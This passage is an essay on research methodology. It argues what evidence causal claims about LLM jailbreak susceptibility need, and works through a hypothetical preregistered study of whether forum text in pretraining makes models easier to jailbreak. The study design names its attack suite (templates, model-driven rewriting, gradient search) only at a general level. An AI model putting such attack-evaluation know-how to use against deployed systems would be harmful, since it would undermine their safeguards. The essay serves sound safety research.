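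Supporting a claim about one recipe takes much less compute for fine-tuning than for pretraining. The base model is part of a fine-tuning recipe, so the researchers only need to repeat the fine-tuning, but their claim has to name the base model.

The weakest part of a study limits what the researchers can claim. Sixteen training runs don't justify "X raises the attack success rate" if nobody checked whether the judge makes different errors in the two arms. The researchers could still write that X raised the judge's score.

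It isn't obvious how many model families a general claim needs. If X had no effect, three families would still all show a difference in the same direction by chance one time in four. Judging by direction alone, a study would need six families to bring that probability below 5% (2 × ½⁶ ≈ 3%). Fewer might be enough with precise estimates, which carry more information than directions, but a single group will rarely be able to test enough families, so most general claims will have to draw on several groups' work.

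Beyer and colleagues want reviewers to reject weak papers. Under this standard, reviewers would instead insist on weaker wording, including in the title and abstract, because a study with one run per arm may be well worth publishing.

### Testing a claim about forum text

One hypothetical claim is that more forum text in pretraining makes models easier to jailbreak. To test it, researchers could pretrain models with one billion parameters on data containing 15% forum posts, and control models on data containing 5%. In the control data, pages from other websites would replace the missing 10% and match the forum posts in length, subject and year. All models would train on the same amount of text.

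Each run uses posts from a different random selection of forums, because posts from a single forum would only show the effect of that forum. Every model then gets the same safety training, with a new seed for each run. The experiment can't show whether the text's toxicity or its tone matters, but the claim is only about forum text as a whole.

The researchers decide beforehand that an increase of 5 points is the smallest that would matter in practice. With the variation that Chang and colleagues measured between runs, nine runs per arm give an 82% chance of detecting an increase of that size. The 18 models would take about 14,000 chip-hours to train and test. Varying the choice of forums could add noise, and the study would then need more runs.

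The attack suite includes fixed templates, iterative rewriting by another model, and a gradient-based search. Two people check the requests against a written definition of harm before the researchers test every model with the same requests and the same number of attempts. The researchers tune the attacks on other requests and on a model outside the study, so that the attacks don't fit one arm better than the other.

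The main outcome is the average attack success rate (ASR) over the three attack types, with equal weights. If forum text raises the ASR for one type and lowers it for another, the researchers have to name the types instead of claiming that models became easier to jailbreak. They also report results for plain harmful requests, harmless requests and a test of coherent writing, which show whether the forum models have simply become more compliant or less capable.

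For the judge audit, people label 100 random responses from each model without knowing which arm the model belongs to. If they disagree with the judge on one response in ten, these 900 labels per arm are enough to estimate how much the judge's errors contribute to the gap, to within about 3 points. With 100 labels per arm, the margin would be about 9 points, which is too wide for a study of a 5-point effect. UK AISI has published statistical models for assessing a judge and answering the main research question in the same analysis.

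For the main test, the researchers calculate one average ASR per model and compare the nine forum models with the nine controls. If the runs vary as much as expected, the difference will have a 95% margin of about 3.4 points. Following the network's definition of preregistration, they write the conclusion for each possible result before training anything:

| Difference (forum minus control) | 95% interval | Conclusion for this recipe |
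|---|---|---|
| +6 points | 2.6 to 9.4 | Forum text makes the models easier to jailbreak |
| +2.5 points | −0.9 to 5.9 | Undecided |
| +1 point | −2.4 to 4.4 | Any increase is smaller than 5 points |
| −5 points | −8.4 to −1.6 | Forum text makes the models harder to jailbreak |

A measured difference of 1 point or −5 points would refute the claim that forum text has a harmful effect large enough to matter. A measured difference of 2.5 points wouldn't be statistically significant either, but it wouldn't refute the claim, because the true effect could still be 5 points. If forum text makes no difference, the study has an 82% chance of ruling out an increase of 5 points or more.

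The judge audit can overturn any of these conclusions. A 6-point difference doesn't show an effect if the judge's errors could account for all of it. An apparent null result doesn't rule out a 5-point effect if the judge may have missed enough harm in the forum models to hide one.

If the result is clearly positive, the researchers could claim that raising the share of forum text from 5% to 15% makes models trained with this recipe easier to jailbreak. To extend the claim beyond this recipe, someone would have to repeat the study with other model families and a second judge. A study could use less compute by starting from existing models and adding forum text near the end of pretraining, but it would only support a claim about forum text added at that stage.

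### Who can afford it

An objection to strict standards is that they would leave causal claims to large companies, which have a stake in the answers. Many university groups can't devote 14,000 chip-hours to one question.

Each of these models takes a lot of compute, and more efficient testing won't reduce it much. Testing accounts for only about 2 of the 777 chip-hours that each model needs, so a tool like UK AISI's, which stops a test once the estimates are precise enough, would save little.

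These groups can still publish associations and single comparisons, and they can repeat fine-tuning runs, so the standard need not shut them out. Lower standards also increase the total work for the field. Beyer and colleagues point out that when each paper tests its own small selection of requests, later researchers have to retrain models and rerun older methods to make a fair comparison.

The objection does justify changing the standard so that the runs needn't all come from one group. Nine groups could agree on a protocol in advance, and each could train one model with the extra forum text and one without. Because each group would compare its own two models, differences between the groups' equipment and methods would largely cancel out. Together, the groups could support a causal claim that none of them could afford to test alone.

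### Whether the results come too late

Another objection is that developers replace their models so quickly that a careful study describes models nobody uses any more. But training takes much less time than designing the study, labelling responses and getting through peer review. On 64 chips, all 18 models in the forum study would be ready in about nine days. Researchers can also post their results before review.

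The objection also assumes that findings about old models don't apply to new ones. If so, a quick study's findings go out of date just as fast, and they were less reliable to begin with. If the effect of forum text persists across model generations, a careful study remains useful after its models are replaced.

Nobody knows in advance which effects will persist, so the standard should require researchers who make a general claim to state when the tested models were made. They should also publish a protocol that others can rerun on newer models. If nobody has retested a general claim for several model generations, readers should treat it as a claim about only the recipes in the original studies.

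### When one success is enough

A single successful attack can prove that a model has a weakness, as Chouldechova and colleagues accept. They note that people often attack models to find examples of bad behavior or unexpected problems, not to measure anything, and they exempt such work from most of their argument.

If a company claims that its model never helps with a certain crime, one real counterexample refutes the claim, without a control group or a second training run. Someone still has to read the model's response, because a judge may have flagged a harmless one.

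A successful attack doesn't show why the model failed. If a model trained on forum text gives dangerous instructions, a model trained without that text might do the same. Someone who blames the forum text therefore has to meet the standard for causal claims, while someone who only reports that the attack worked does not.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The most serious objection is that waiting for proof can be dangerous. If forum text does make models less safe, companies might release several unsafe models while researchers are still training their control models.

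The standard doesn't stop anyone from publishing a warning, since "may be a cause" is available as soon as there is an association. Nor does a company need to be sure of a cause before it acts. Let p be the probability that forum text makes models less safe, and q the probability that it makes them safer. Removing it is worthwhile on average if

p × B > q × L + C

where B is the benefit of removing it if it is harmful, L is the loss if it was helping, and C is the cost of removal. Suppose B and L are both 100 and C is 5, in whatever units the company uses. With p = 30% and q = 10%, removing forum text is worthwhile (30 against 15), even though it is probably not harmful. With p = 30% and q = 30%, it isn't (30 against 35).

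People who argue for a precaution often assume that q is zero. This is risky here because Li and colleagues found some signs that toxic text in pretraining can make a model easier to control. Confounding can also reverse the direction of an association, so comparing released models may give little evidence of whether p or q is larger.

This objection only affects when the standard applies. A precaution can rest on weaker evidence than a causal claim if its supporters call it a precaution and state their evidence. Retesting a model's safety after every round of fine-tuning is cheap and very unlikely to make the model less safe, so an association is reason enough to do it. Removing forum text from pretraining data is expensive, can't be undone until the next model is trained, and might make the model less safe, so a company should want at least a controlled experiment first.
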